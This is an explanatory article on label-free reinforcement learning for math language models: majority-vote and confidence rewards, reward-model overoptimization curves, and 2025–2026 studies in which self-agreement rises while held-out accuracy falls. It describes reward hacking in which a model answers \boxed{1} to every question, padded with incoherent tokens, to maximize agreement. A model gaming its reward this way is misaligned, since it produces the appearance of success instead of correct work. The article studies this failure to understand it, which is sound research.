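# Rising self-reward and falling accuracy when language models are trained without labels

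## Training without labels, and the quantities that get measured

A language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, drawing each from a probability distribution over its vocabulary. In reinforcement learning, the model writes responses, a procedure gives each one a numerical reward, and an update changes the model's probabilities to make high-reward responses more likely. For mathematics problems, the procedure is usually a program that compares the final answer with the correct one and returns 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. Developers trained reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 this way. The method needs a correct answer for every training problem.

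Correct answers cost money to collect, and for some hard problems nobody has them. In 2025 several research groups tried label-free training, which takes the reward from the model's own outputs instead. The reward may be the model's confidence in its response, or how well that response agrees with the model's other responses to the same question. Both are proxy rewards, used in the hope that raising them also raises accuracy. Accuracy often does rise at first, but in many runs accuracy on problems outside the training set peaks and then drops while the proxy reward keeps climbing. Understanding how this happens requires looking closely at a single training step and distinguishing several measurements that are easy to confuse.

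### One training step

The most common version of label-free training relies on a vote. Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) proposed it in *TTRL* and called it test-time reinforcement learning because they trained on the test questions themselves. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) independently developed nearly the same algorithm in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* and called it Self-Rewarded Training.

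Each training step begins with a batch of questions (16 in the runs of Shafayat and colleagues). The model writes 32 complete responses, or rollouts, to each question. A parser extracts the final answer from each rollout, and the most frequent answer becomes the pseudo-label, which training treats as correct. A rollout earns a reward of 1 if its answer matches the pseudo-label and 0 if it does not. This majority-vote reward is the only difference from ordinary training with a checker, which compares each answer with the correct one. It adds little computation because the ordinary method already samples a group of rollouts for each question.

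Implementations differ in some details. Shafayat and colleagues exclude rollouts without a readable answer from the vote, and drop the question if no rollout has one. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SeRL*, break ties in favour of the shortest answer. Zuo and colleagues sample 64 rollouts for the vote and then train on only 32 of them.

The step does not use the raw rewards directly. It first compares each one with the average of its group, and the difference is called the advantage. A common formula, which *SelectTTRL* (2026) writes out for the voting case, also divides by the spread:

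advantage = (reward − group average) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards + a tiny constant)

The update then changes the model's parameters to make rollouts with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable, in proportion to the size of the advantage. If every rollout in a group earns the same reward, all the advantages are zero and the question contributes nothing to the step, a case Fang and colleagues filter out. This happens with a checker when all the rollouts are right or all are wrong, and with a vote when they all give the same answer, right or wrong. Lock-in here means that nearly all, but not all, rollouts for a question give the same answer, whether or not it is correct.

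At the next step the model has changed a little. It writes new rollouts, and the vote starts afresh.

### Eight rollouts and a wrong majority

Suppose the model is asked how many positive divisors 360 has. The correct answer is 24. The model writes eight rollouts, of which five end in 18, two in 24 and one in 20, so the pseudo-label is 18. Each advantage below is the rollout's reward minus the group's average reward, before any division by the spread.

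| Rollouts | Answer | Reward from the vote | Reward from a checker | Same reward? | Advantage, vote | Advantage, checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 18 (wrong) | 1 | 0 | no | +0.375 | −0.25 |
| 2 | 24 (correct) | 0 | 1 | no | −0.625 | +0.75 |
| 1 | 20 (wrong) | 0 | 0 | yes | −0.625 | −0.25 |

Four numbers describe this group.

- The **agreement rate** is the average majority-vote reward, 5/8.
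- The **true reward**, the average a checker would have given, is 2/8.
- The **label accuracy** is the share of questions whose pseudo-label is correct. There is one question here and its pseudo-label is wrong, so it is 0.
- The **reward accuracy** is the share of rollouts whose reward from the vote equals the reward from a checker. Only the rollout that ended in 20 qualifies, which makes it 1/8.

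The last of these is easy to get wrong. The two correct rollouts count against it, because a checker would have given them a reward of 1 and the vote gave them 0. The equation in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) gives this result, though a prose example in the same paper wrongly calls the zero for a correct minority rollout appropriate. As the advantage column shows, the update makes the two correct rollouts less likely and the five wrong ones more likely.

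A wrong pseudo-label sometimes does less damage. If two of eight rollouts share a wrong answer and the other six give six different wrong answers, label accuracy is again 0, but reward accuracy is 6/8 because those six correctly receive zero reward. Zuo and colleagues call this a "lucky hit" and found it on a large scale when they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model, on the AIME 2024 competition problems. At the start of the run, the majority answer was correct for only 37% of the questions, yet 92% of the rewards were correct, because the model's answers were so scattered that the most frequent one made up just 16.6% of the total. Reward accuracy stayed above 75% during the run, even though label accuracy rarely passed 50%.

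When the majority answer is right, every reward is right. When it is wrong, the rewards are mistaken for rollouts that gave the majority answer and for those that gave the correct one, so reward accuracy equals 1 minus the agreement rate minus the true reward (in the first example, 1 − 5/8 − 2/8 = 1/8). It therefore can't exceed 1 minus the agreement rate. The lucky hit does provide the protection that Zuo and colleagues describe, but that protection depends on disagreement among the rollouts, and training rewards agreement.

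*On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates two reasons the majority answer can be wrong. The model's most probable answer may itself be wrong, in which case more rollouts only confirm the error. Or the most probable answer may be correct but lose by chance in a small sample, in which case more rollouts help. We cannot tell from eight rollouts alone which of the two produced the 18.

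### Accuracy, confidence and distance from the start

The agreement rate and the reward accuracy belong to the training questions. What a user of the model cares about is accuracy on other questions, and here that means held-out accuracy: the share of correct responses on problems that training did not touch. Shafayat and colleagues trained on one collection of problems and tested on three others. In the main results of Zuo and colleagues the training questions and the test questions are the same, so those scores, though training never used the answers, are not held-out accuracy in this sense. (They also tested a model trained on one benchmark on the others, and those scores are.)

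The usual score is pass@1, the probability that a single response is correct. A benchmark such as AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so with one response to each, a single lucky guess raises the score by more than three points. Researchers therefore sample many responses per problem and average. A problem the model solves in 8 of 32 samples scores 0.25, and the benchmark score is the mean over all problems. Shafayat and colleagues use 32 samples, as do He and colleagues, who call the result avg@32. Averaging removes most of the noise from sampling, but not the noise from having only 30 problems.

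This average can differ from the accuracy of the majority answer. A problem with 5 correct responses out of 8 adds 0.625 to the average and 1 to majority accuracy. A problem with 2 correct out of 8, as in the divisor example, adds 0.25 to the average and 0 to majority accuracy. A model can therefore improve its pass@1 just by giving its existing majority answer more often.

Confidence rewards work differently from voting: they score each rollout from the probabilities the model gave to tokens while writing it, so they need neither a group to vote nor an answer that a parser can read. The one that matters most for what follows is self-certainty, the average distance of the model's next-token distributions from the uniform distribution. For a rollout of T tokens and a vocabulary of V tokens, He and colleagues write it as

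self-certainty = (1/T) · Σₜ KL(U ‖ pₜ) = −log V − (1/(T·V)) · Σₜ Σᵥ log pₜ(v)

Here pₜ is the distribution from which the model draws token t, U gives every token the same probability 1/V, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution lies from another. For example, with a vocabulary of four tokens, self-certainty is 0 if all four have probability 0.25, about 0.43 if the probabilities are 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, and about 2.08 if they are 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01. Self-certainty does not depend on whether the likely token is a good one. Confidence rewards provide no majority answer to check, so He and colleagues take the most confident rollout for each question and define label accuracy as the share of questions on which that rollout is correct.

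The same divergence can also compare whole models. KL divergence from the start measures how far training has moved the model's output distribution. To estimate it, researchers sample responses from the current model, compute the logarithm of each response's probability under the current model divided by its probability under the original model, and average the results. The estimate is zero while the two models are identical. Shafayat and colleagues report an average per token, while other studies use whole responses, so figures from different papers are often not comparable. Many training recipes also subtract a small multiple of this divergence from the objective to keep the model close to the original.

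Agreement rate, self-certainty, entropy and KL divergence from the starting model can be measured without correct answers. Entropy is the spread of the next-token distributions, and it usually shrinks as the model grows more certain. Held-out accuracy, label accuracy, reward accuracy and the true reward all require correct answers. The researchers who publish these curves have the answers but keep them out of training. Someone who used label-free training because no answers existed could measure only the first four quantities, and these can look excellent during a collapse, the late stage of a run in which accuracy has fallen far below its peak while the proxy reward is high.

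### Goodhart's law and the judge that stood still

Optimizing a stand-in for the real goal can make it a worse guide to that goal. Goodhart's law is an old statement of this problem. It is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote about British monetary policy in 1975, and is usually worded as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The best-known measurement of the effect in language models predates label-free training by some years. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) studied reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which the reward comes from a reward model, a network trained to predict which of two responses people prefer.

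Human judgements were too expensive for the number of measurements the researchers wanted, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead and treated its scores as the true reward. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and the researchers used the labels to train smaller reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model against one of the small reward models and used the large one to score its responses along the way. The small model's score rose, while the large model's score rose to a peak and then fell.

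For reinforcement learning a simple curve fitted the true score well:

R(d) = d · (α − β · log d), where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the start

The term with α is the gain from optimisation, and the term with β reduces that gain. Setting the slope to zero puts the peak at d = exp(α/β − 1), and the curve returns to its starting value at e (about 2.7) times that distance. The authors note that the formula likely fails close to the origin, where its slope is infinite. In the fits, α was nearly the same for all sizes of reward model, while β shrank as the reward model grew, so the peak came at a greater distance with larger reward models.

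Gao and colleagues also asked what kind of error could make the true score fall rather than just lag behind the proxy. If the proxy equals the true score plus independent, well-behaved noise, optimisation partly selects for noise, so the true score rises more slowly than the proxy but still rises. Their best guess was that the true score falls because the language model drifts towards responses unlike those the reward model was trained on. For example, a reward model might have learned that longer answers are better, which was true in its training data, and keep rewarding length far beyond the point where it helps.

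They also cautioned against using KL divergence to compare the amount of optimisation across methods. It gave clean curves within one method, but reinforcement learning produced far more divergence than best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses and keeps the one with the highest score. A model can move a long way in directions unrelated to the reward, and a small, well-aimed change can alter its behaviour a great deal.

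The curve has held up in other settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted it to methods that learn from preference pairs without a separate reward model, using win rates judged by GPT-4 as the true score. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) repeated the 2022 design with a 70-billion-parameter model to supply the true scores, and asked how the amount of preference data limits the gain. They found that with M preference comparisons and a KL budget of K, the attainable gain grows roughly as the square root of log M or K, whichever is smaller. Once K passes roughly log M, a larger budget does not increase the gain without more comparisons from outside.

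Label-free training shows the same rise and fall as these studies, but its source of reward changes during the run. In the 2022 experiments the reward model was fixed, so a given response would have earned the same score at the first step and at the last. This also let the researchers vary the reward model and the model being trained separately. When they replaced a language model of 1.2 billion parameters with one of 6 billion, the true score peaked at almost the same KL divergence. A majority vote doesn't allow this separation, because the votes are sampled from the model being trained, which changes at every update. The same rollout giving 18 as the number of divisors of 360 may earn 0 at one step and 1 a hundred steps later.

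Zuo and colleagues count it as a strength that the majority vote changes during training, because a model that improves also votes better. When they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on problems from the AMC, another mathematics competition, its average accuracy ended more than 20 points above the accuracy its majority vote had at the start. Training on a fixed set of initial pseudo-labels would not obviously have led to this result. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the same loop reinforcing errors, where a false but popular answer earns the reward and its share of the vote grows from round to round.

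Gao and colleagues also considered updating the judge during training. If people supply new comparisons k times, and the reward model learns from them each time, their formula predicts a final true score higher by β · d · log k, assuming α and β stay the same between rounds. Label-free training updates its judge at every step, but the new judgements come from the model itself and add no outside information about which answers are correct.

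## The 2025 experiments in which agreement rose and accuracy fell

### Gains on small sets of test questions

In the first results for majority-vote training, accuracy mostly rose. In April 2025 Zuo and colleagues reported that the method raised the score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on AIME 2024 from 12.9% to 40.2% without the model being given any correct answers. The same model went from 35.6% to 68.1% on the AMC problems and from 46.7% to 83.4% on MATH-500, a set of 500 problems from an older mathematics benchmark. Its score fell only on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, from 29.1% to 27.7%. The other five models in the main comparison improved on all four benchmarks, though by less than five points on GPQA-Diamond.

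These runs used very little data. The researchers trained a separate copy of the model on each benchmark's questions, with 80 passes through AIME 2024, 30 through AMC and 10 through MATH-500. AIME 2024 has 30 problems, so 80 passes come to 2,400 question visits, and the ten passes through MATH-500 come to 5,000. Each copy was tested on the same questions it had trained on. Copies of Qwen2.5-Math-7B also improved substantially on benchmarks they had not trained on, so the training had done more than make them memorize a list of answers.

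For comparison, the researchers also trained the same model on the MATH-500 test questions with rewards from a checker that used the correct answers. Training on the test questions doesn't produce a fair benchmark score, but it gives an idea of how much the model could gain from perfect rewards on those questions. The accuracy curve of the label-free run came close to that of the run with correct answers.

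Perhaps the model had only learned to give its old majority answer every time. He and colleagues later checked this by sampling the original Qwen2.5-Math-7B 1,024 times per problem. Its majority answer was correct on 50.8% of the problems, and more votes had almost stopped helping, since 128 samples already gave 50.1%. After majority-vote training, a single response was correct 68.1% of the time on average. A model that merely repeated its original majority answers would have stopped near 51%. (The text of the paper gives AIME 2024 as the benchmark, but the trained scores for both models in this comparison are identical to the AMC scores in the 2025 paper, so AMC is probably what they measured.)

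Some of the gain probably had little to do with mathematics. Zuo and colleagues divided MATH-500 into its five levels of difficulty and trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on each level separately. Before training, the model solved 25.9% of the easiest problems but 36.3% of the problems two levels harder, which is hard to explain if it failed because of the mathematics. After training, it solved 71.2% of the easiest problems, and its average response to them shrank from 2,339 tokens to 624. On the hardest level, accuracy rose much less, from 22.3% to 39.2%. Other researchers, cited by He and colleagues, attribute the early gains of label-free training to learning the correct output format. The shorter responses and large gains on easy problems fit that explanation but don't prove it.

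Some of Zuo and colleagues' training runs on AIME 2024 failed, either because they sampled responses at a temperature of 0.6 instead of 1.0 (a lower temperature makes the model favour its most likely tokens more strongly) or because they chose an unsuitable batch size. The entropy of the model's output stayed high throughout these runs, so the model never settled, which is a different problem from settling on wrong answers. Zuo and colleagues wrote that a vote taken from the model itself "mitigates reward hacking", which means raising the reward without doing the intended task. They also suggested that their method would enable "unbounded lifelong learning on large-scale datasets", but they left training on large datasets to future work.

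### Thousands of new questions

A month later, Shafayat and colleagues reported what happened on larger datasets. They took the same Qwen2.5-Math-7B and trained it on three collections of problems:

- **DAPO**, 17,398 problems, mostly from a website that trains students for mathematics competitions;
- **MATH-12K**, the 12,000 training problems of the benchmark from which MATH-500 comes;
- **AIME 1983–2023**, 919 problems from past rounds of the AIME competition.

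For held-out accuracy they used AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and AMC, and averaged the three scores to reduce noise.

Each training step used 16 questions, with 32 rollouts per question. The update compared each rollout's reward with the average of the other 31, without dividing by the spread. The researchers also subtracted a KL penalty from the reward, with a coefficient of 0.001. For every training set, they did a parallel control run on correct answers.

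At first, training on the vote worked about as well as training on the correct answers. On all three training sets, held-out accuracy peaked at roughly double the original model's. With MATH-12K and AIME 1983–2023, the peak matched the control's best accuracy within statistical uncertainty. With DAPO, the peak was about 75% of the control's final accuracy.

In the DAPO run, held-out accuracy peaked after about 400 to 600 steps and then began to fall, while the control kept improving slowly. AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and AMC each showed this pattern, with peaks close enough together that a developer could use a small labelled set to decide when to stop. Noise could explain a dip on one test this small, but it is a much less plausible explanation for three scores that start falling at about the same time and keep falling.

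At 16 questions per step, accuracy peaked after 6,400 to 9,600 questions, between a third and just over half of one pass through DAPO. Unless the sampling repeated questions within a pass, the model was still training on new problems when its accuracy began to fall, so too much training on the same ones can't be the cause. Zuo and colleagues had trained their model on each AIME problem 80 times, and its accuracy rose. Shafayat and colleagues also found no collapse when they trained on small test sets.

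The agreement rate jumped at about the time the held-out scores collapsed, and KL divergence from the starting model rose sharply when the scores began to deteriorate. Neither measure requires correct answers. The training was succeeding by its own standard, since the model was agreeing with itself more than ever. Steady progress in mathematics would probably not produce such a sudden jump in agreement, but finding an easy way to agree would. The curves don't show which change came first, because they all moved at nearly the same time.

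### A boxed 1 for every question

Shafayat and colleagues then read the model's outputs and found that after 1,200 steps, a little over one pass through DAPO, it answered every question with `\boxed{1}` surrounded by incoherent tokens. The model uses `\boxed{}` to mark its final answer. The paper prints three examples next to the original model's responses. The table adds the correct answers, which are easy to work out.

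| Question | Correct answer | Original model | After 1,200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| How many positive perfect squares below 2023 are divisible by 5? | 8 | A sensible step-by-step solution | "espionage—", then `\boxed{1}` |
| 2³ − 1³ + 4³ − 3³ + … + 18³ − 17³ | 3159 | 4046 | "drained,", `\boxed{1}`, "Zac MemoryStream" |
| In which bases above 9 does the number written 17 divide the one written 97? | 21 and 49 | A correct equation, then a plan to solve it with code | A row of slashes, then `\boxed{1}` |

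The original model's answer to the sum of cubes is wrong, but it is an attempt to solve the problem, unlike the trained model's answer.

This behaviour could last because of how the reward is computed. The parser extracts only the boxed answer, so a stray "espionage" does not lower the reward. If all 32 rollouts end in 1, they all earn the full reward, and only the small KL penalty pushes the model back towards solving problems. The model will still be right on problems whose answer is 1.

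Shafayat and colleagues give a short theoretical argument for why accuracy fell. The objective rewards consistency whether or not the answer is correct, so a model that gives the same response to every question achieves the highest possible reward. A model that solves every problem in all 32 rollouts achieves the same reward, as does one that gives a different wrong answer to each question but repeats that answer in every rollout. The argument therefore shows that the objective permits the collapse, but not that training must end there. To show that, they also need to claim that a constant answer is easier to learn than the mathematics on some problems. They suspected that harder problems make this more likely, and found no fall in accuracy within the same amount of training when they kept only the easiest third of DAPO.

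The argument also doesn't explain why the model gives the same answer to every question. The vote only compares answers to the same question, so the reward doesn't favour answering 1 to both the perfect squares and the sum of cubes over answering 7 to one and 12 to the other. The common answer must come from the way an update on one question changes the model's responses to others. Shafayat and colleagues make a similar conjecture, that when training keeps introducing new questions, a habit that produces agreement on all of them is more useful than a separate stable answer for each.

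### The other training sets and a larger model

On AIME 1983–2023, majority-vote training did as well as the control or better over ten passes. Ten passes through 919 problems, 16 at a time, take about 575 steps, and the DAPO run needed 400 to 600 just to reach its peak. The AIME run therefore ended at about the point where accuracy began to fall on DAPO, so we can't tell from it whether accuracy would also have fallen with more training.

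The reports on MATH-12K are contradictory. In the main text, Shafayat and colleagues report a noticeable collapse when they trained on it for more than two passes. In the appendix, however, they describe performance on MATH-12K as stable and, in a figure caption, report gains similar to the control's on all four held-out tests (the usual three plus MATH-500). The statements would be compatible if the runs in the figure ended before the collapse. Two passes through 12,000 problems take 1,500 steps, which is longer than the model trained on DAPO needed to reach `\boxed{1}`. But they don't offer this explanation, and MATH-12K is weak evidence either way. At most it suggests that accuracy can fall later when the training problems are easier.

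A repeat of the experiment used Qwen3-14B-Base, a model twice the size with different pre-training. The base version was chosen because the ordinary Qwen3-14B had already been trained further on reasoning tasks. Performance again collapsed on DAPO and stayed stable on MATH-12K, while the results on AIME 1983–2023 were mixed. The DAPO collapse is therefore unlikely to have been peculiar to one set of starting weights. However, both models belong to the Qwen family, and both runs used the same training problems and code.

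### The 2026 replication

In March 2026, He, Zuo and colleagues published a closer study of the same pattern. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on DAPO-17k, once with the majority-vote reward and once with correct answers, and tested both runs on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and AMC 2023. Shafayat and colleagues had taken their training problems from the same source, but much of their set-up was different.

| | Shafayat and colleagues, DAPO run | He and colleagues, main run |
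|---|---|---|
| Model | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen3-1.7B-Base |
| Questions per step | 16 | 64 |
| Rollouts per question | 32 | 8 |
| Rollouts per step | 512 | 512 |
| KL penalty | 0.001 | none |
| Longest response | 3,072 tokens | 7,168 tokens |
| Steps in one pass | about 1,090 | about 270 |

The early part of the run looked much like the 2025 runs. Rewarding agreement with the majority vote worked as well as rewarding correct answers on all three tests, and at times better. As training continued, the agreement rate kept rising while held-out accuracy fell. This run had no KL penalty, so the weak penalty in the 2025 runs can't have caused the fall there, though it didn't prevent it either.

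He and colleagues plotted reward accuracy alongside the other curves, and it fell too. This plot is useful because held-out accuracy can drop even when the rewards are good, if the model specialises too much in its training questions. Here the rewards on the training questions were themselves getting worse.

However, reward accuracy can fall towards label accuracy even if the majority answers used as pseudo-labels stay the same, because growing agreement removes the lucky hits. In the AIME 2024 run of Zuo and colleagues, reward accuracy would have dropped from 92% to 37% if the model had kept its initial majority answers and given them in every rollout. He and colleagues found that label accuracy held up better under majority voting than under several confidence rewards, so part of the decline in reward accuracy may have come from the loss of lucky hits.

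More wrong rewards do not always do proportionally more harm, because a question contributes nothing to the update when the model gives the same wrong answer every time. The drop in held-out accuracy is still the clearest sign of damage, and falling reward accuracy helps explain what might cause that drop.

The paper gives different impressions of how far performance fell in this run. When presenting the main result, He and colleagues describe a decline in held-out accuracy and call it obvious reward hacking. When they compare five kinds of reward, they write that majority voting degrades gradually and does not collapse within one pass through the data. In an appendix on tuning, they call training with eight rollouts per question stable over a full pass. The most natural reading is that accuracy declined from its peak during the first pass but did not collapse. When they combined the settings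 that had proved most stable and trained for longer, performance collapsed at around 1,000 steps, or nearly four passes.

The experiments also differed in what happened to entropy. Shafayat et al. report that after the collapse, the text before the fixed final answer was essentially random, with very high entropy. He et al. found that majority-vote training reduced entropy faster than training with correct answers. These findings need not conflict, because a majority vote constrains only the final answer. A model can become more predictable during the first few hundred steps, and much later write almost anything before `\boxed{1}` without losing reward. But the experiments also used different models, response lengths and KL penalties, and nobody has shown that a single run passes through both stages. A collapsed model therefore can't be assumed to have low entropy.

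### What the control rules out

In both studies, the labelled control run and the run without labels had the same starting model, training problems and tests, and differed only in where the reward came from. A learning rate that was too high, a limit on response length that cut off good solutions, or enough faulty problems in DAPO to impair any model trained on it would therefore have hurt both runs. The labelled run kept improving, so a general fault in the training set-up is not a good explanation for the other run's fall in accuracy.

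A learning rate that is safe with correct rewards may still be too high when many of the rewards are wrong. To test this kind of concern, He and colleagues varied four training settings across five label-free rewards, and performance eventually got worse in nearly all of the combinations. Some lasted much longer than others, so the settings matter, but they don't seem to fully explain the decline.

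The control also changes two things at once, because a checker's rewards contain no errors and stay fixed during training. If accuracy falls under the vote and rises under the checker, the cause could be the errors in the vote's labels, the changes in those labels during training, or both. A run with fixed pseudo-labels that contain errors can help separate these causes. Shafayat and colleagues found that training was much more stable when they took the labels from the original model and never updated them.

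The control does not explain the timing either. Both studies used 512 rollouts per step, so the model wrote comparable amounts of text per step. Yet Shafayat and colleagues saw the peak at 400 to 600 steps, while the main run of He and colleagues was already declining within a single pass of about 270 steps. The studies differed in the model, the number of rollouts per vote, the KL penalty and the permitted length, and any of these could explain the gap. He and colleagues argue that the timing depends mostly on the starting model, in particular on whether its confident answers tend to be correct. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* notes that the theory still lacks a formal account of when a model's own majority answers are reliable.

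## Why agreement rises on a single question whether or not the answer is right

Suppose the model trains only on the question about the divisors of 360. It answers 18 with probability 5/8, the correct 24 with probability 2/8 and 20 with probability 1/8. These are the shares from the earlier eight rollouts, treated for now as exact probabilities to remove sampling noise. How training changes the probability of 18 then depends only on 18's share of the rollouts.

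### The odds of the majority answer

He and colleagues model a training step as a trade-off. The new model should earn as much reward as possible, but it pays a price for moving away from the model at the start of the step:

maximize: average reward − β · KL(new model ‖ current model)

The constant β sets the price. A standard result gives the best new model exactly: multiply the current probability of each rollout by exp(reward/β), then rescale so that the probabilities add up to 1. The majority-vote reward is either 1 or 0. Every rollout that ends in the majority answer is therefore multiplied by the same number, g = exp(1/β), which is greater than 1, and the others keep their weight until the rescaling. If the majority answer has total probability p before the step, the step moves it towards

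p* = p·g / (p·g + 1 − p)

The formula is simpler in terms of odds, p/(1 − p). A full step multiplies the odds of the majority answer by g.

With g = 2, the odds of 18 go from 5:3 to 10:3, so its probability rises from 0.63 to 0.77. The probability of the correct answer, 24, drops from 0.25 to 0.15, and that of 20 drops from 0.13 to 0.08. 24 stays exactly twice as likely as 20 because the update shrinks the probability of every minority answer by the same factor, whether or not the answer is correct. A second step raises the odds of 18 to 20:3, a probability of 0.87.

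A real update covers only part of the distance from p to p*. The main run of He and colleagues had no KL penalty, so g can't be looked up in the training settings and is best understood as a stand-in for the size of the step. To see what actual updates do, they trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on four MATH-500 problems, one at a time, with 1,024 rollouts per step. The share of rollouts that gave the majority answer rose as follows.

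| Problem | Step 1 | Step 15 | Step 20 | Step 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12.7% | 48.9% | 91.1% | 99.8% |
| B | 6.6% | 26.4% | 79.9% | 99.0% |
| C | 15.1% | 51.4% | 90.1% | 99.4% |
| D | 11.3% | 43.6% | 84.3% | 98.5% |

The direction is as predicted, but g is clearly not constant. The odds less than doubled over the first four steps, then grew seven- to elevenfold between steps 15 and 20, and their growth slowed again near the end. We should expect this from an update that compares each reward with the group average, because the model learns most from a group that is evenly split and very little from one in which nearly all the rewards are the same.

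### From one step to certainty

He and colleagues turn the single step into a theorem about the whole run. It has two assumptions:

- **Stable majority:** the most frequent answer at every step is the one that was most frequent at the start.
- **Effective learning:** every step raises the probability of that answer.

By the theorem, the probability of the majority answer then converges to 1, and its distance from 1 shrinks geometrically, by a factor of 1/g per step. Among rollouts that end in the majority answer, the final model keeps the same relative proportions as the original model, so it still produces the various rollouts that end in 18 but none that end in 24.

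As stated, the effective-learning assumption is too weak for this conclusion. A probability could go from 0.5 to 0.6, 0.65, 0.675 and so on, rising at every step, and never pass 0.7. The proof in the appendix uses the stronger assumption that each step covers at least a fixed share of the distance from p to p*. The factor of 1/g holds only if every step covers the whole distance. With g = 2 and steps that cover a tenth of that distance, the gap to certainty shrinks by about 5% per step near the end instead of by half.

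Each step probably doesn't cover even a fixed share of the remaining distance to 1, because the updates get smaller as the rollouts come to agree. In the simplest model, with one freely adjustable score per answer and no division by the spread of the rewards, the share shrinks with each step. The probability still converges to 1, but more slowly than in the theorem. This matters little for explaining rising agreement, since 50 steps were enough to take all four problems above 98%.

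The reference point in the trade-off matters more. The theorem's penalty applies only to distance from the model at the start of the current step, so nothing holds the model near its original state. A penalty on distance from the original model would cap the odds at g times their original value, however long the run. But the coefficient of 0.001 that Shafayat and colleagues used corresponds to g = exp(1000), which is too large to limit the odds in practice.

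Zhang, Yao and colleagues had made a similar claim in June 2025 in *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth*. They proposed a reward called CoVo, which scores how steadily the intermediate steps of a rollout point towards its final answer. In Proposition 1, they criticise majority-vote rewards, arguing that the probability of the model's most likely answer converges to 1 and that reward hacking follows if that answer is wrong. They assume an independent score for each possible response and a negligible KL penalty.

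Their proof shows that the log-probability of the favoured answer rises at every step and can't exceed 0. They conclude that it must reach 0, which leaves the same gap as before, because a rising quantity can level off below its bound. The conclusion is still correct in their simplified setting. There, the expected step depends only on the current probabilities and is not zero until the favoured answer has probability 1, so the probability can't level off at 0.7, for example. The proof also treats the most frequent answer in each sample as the model's most probable answer, so it assumes a stable majority without listing that assumption.

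In support of the proposition, Zhang and colleagues point to training curves for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, in which performance collapses under majority voting while the reward accuracy of CoVo stays high. The curves are further evidence that the collapse happens, but they don't test the proposition, because they come from a network trained on a large set of questions and the proposition concerns one question with its own adjustable scores. The paper's main results also show no sign of a collapse. The majority-vote version of this model scores 67.8% on MATH-500, slightly above the 67.4% of a version trained on correct answers. Those scores may come from before the collapse.

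### A small peak from fixed majorities

The following example shows what happens to accuracy over a whole training set if agreement rises on every question, whether or not the answer is right. Suppose that the model answers half the questions correctly with probability 0.7. On the other half, one wrong answer has probability 0.5, the correct answer has probability 0.3, and other wrong answers share the remaining 0.2. Let g = 2, let every step cover the full distance, and let no question affect any other.

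| Step | Correct answer, first half | Correct answer, second half | Agreement rate | Reward accuracy | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.20 | 0.75 | 0.57 | 0.512 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.12 | 0.85 | 0.54 | 0.512 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.07 | 0.92 | 0.52 | 0.508 |
| 4 | 0.97 | 0.04 | 0.96 | 0.51 | 0.505 |
| Limit | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.500 |

This small example shows the whole pattern of agreement rising steadily, reward accuracy falling, and accuracy peaking and then dropping, even though the pseudo-labels never change and label accuracy is 0.5 at every step. Accuracy peaks because the gains on the first half of the questions shrink sooner than the losses on the second half. In the first step, the correct answer gains 0.12 on the first half and loses 0.10 on the second. By the third step, the gain is under 0.05, because the correct answer is already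 at 0.90 and has little room to rise, while the loss is still above 0.05.

The result in the last row holds in general. If majorities never change, every question ends with its initial majority answer at probability 1, so accuracy on the training questions ends at the accuracy of the initial majority vote. Accuracy can rise or fall, depending on the mix of questions. If four fifths of the questions started at 0.7, accuracy would rise from 0.62 to 0.80 without ever falling. If only one fifth did, it would fall from 0.38 to 0.20, beginning with the first step.

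The fall in accuracy is also limited. On a question with a wrong majority, the wrong answer is more probable than the correct one, so the correct one has a probability below one half. Training can remove at most that probability, so accuracy can never drop from its peak by more than half the proportion of questions with wrong majorities. In the example, the drop is about one percentage point.

Fixed majorities therefore can't explain the worst results of 2025. If a model's majority vote is right on half the training questions and the majorities stay fixed, it will still be right on half of them after any amount of this sharpening. Accuracy can fall to near zero only if wrong majorities replace correct ones, as must have happened when Shafayat and colleagues' model came to answer 1 to every question. Wrong majorities can also become correct, as many must have in the model that Zuo and colleagues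 trained, because its final accuracy was well above that of its original majority vote.

He and colleagues sampled eight rollouts for each of 1,024 questions, computed the majority-answer pseudo-labels once, and made 1,024 small updates from those same rollouts. The agreement rate reached 1, and accuracy on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and AMC 2023 dropped to zero. They take this to confirm that training can reach the end state their formula predicts. However, 1,024 updates on 1,024 questions is only one per question, which would hardly be enough to make all rollouts for that question agree. Most of the agreement probably spread from one question to another, which the single-question theory does not account for. A model that had simply settled on its original majority answers also probably would not score zero on three tests.

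### Problems trained one at a time

He et al. drew 25 problems at random from MATH-500 and trained a separate copy of Qwen3-1.7B-Base on each, for 100 steps with eight rollouts per step. At each step they checked the model's greedy answer, which it produces by always choosing the most likely next token. Training changed whether this answer was correct on only three of the 25 problems. Two answers went from wrong to right and one from right to wrong. On the other 22 problems, the model became more confident, but its answer stayed right or stayed wrong.

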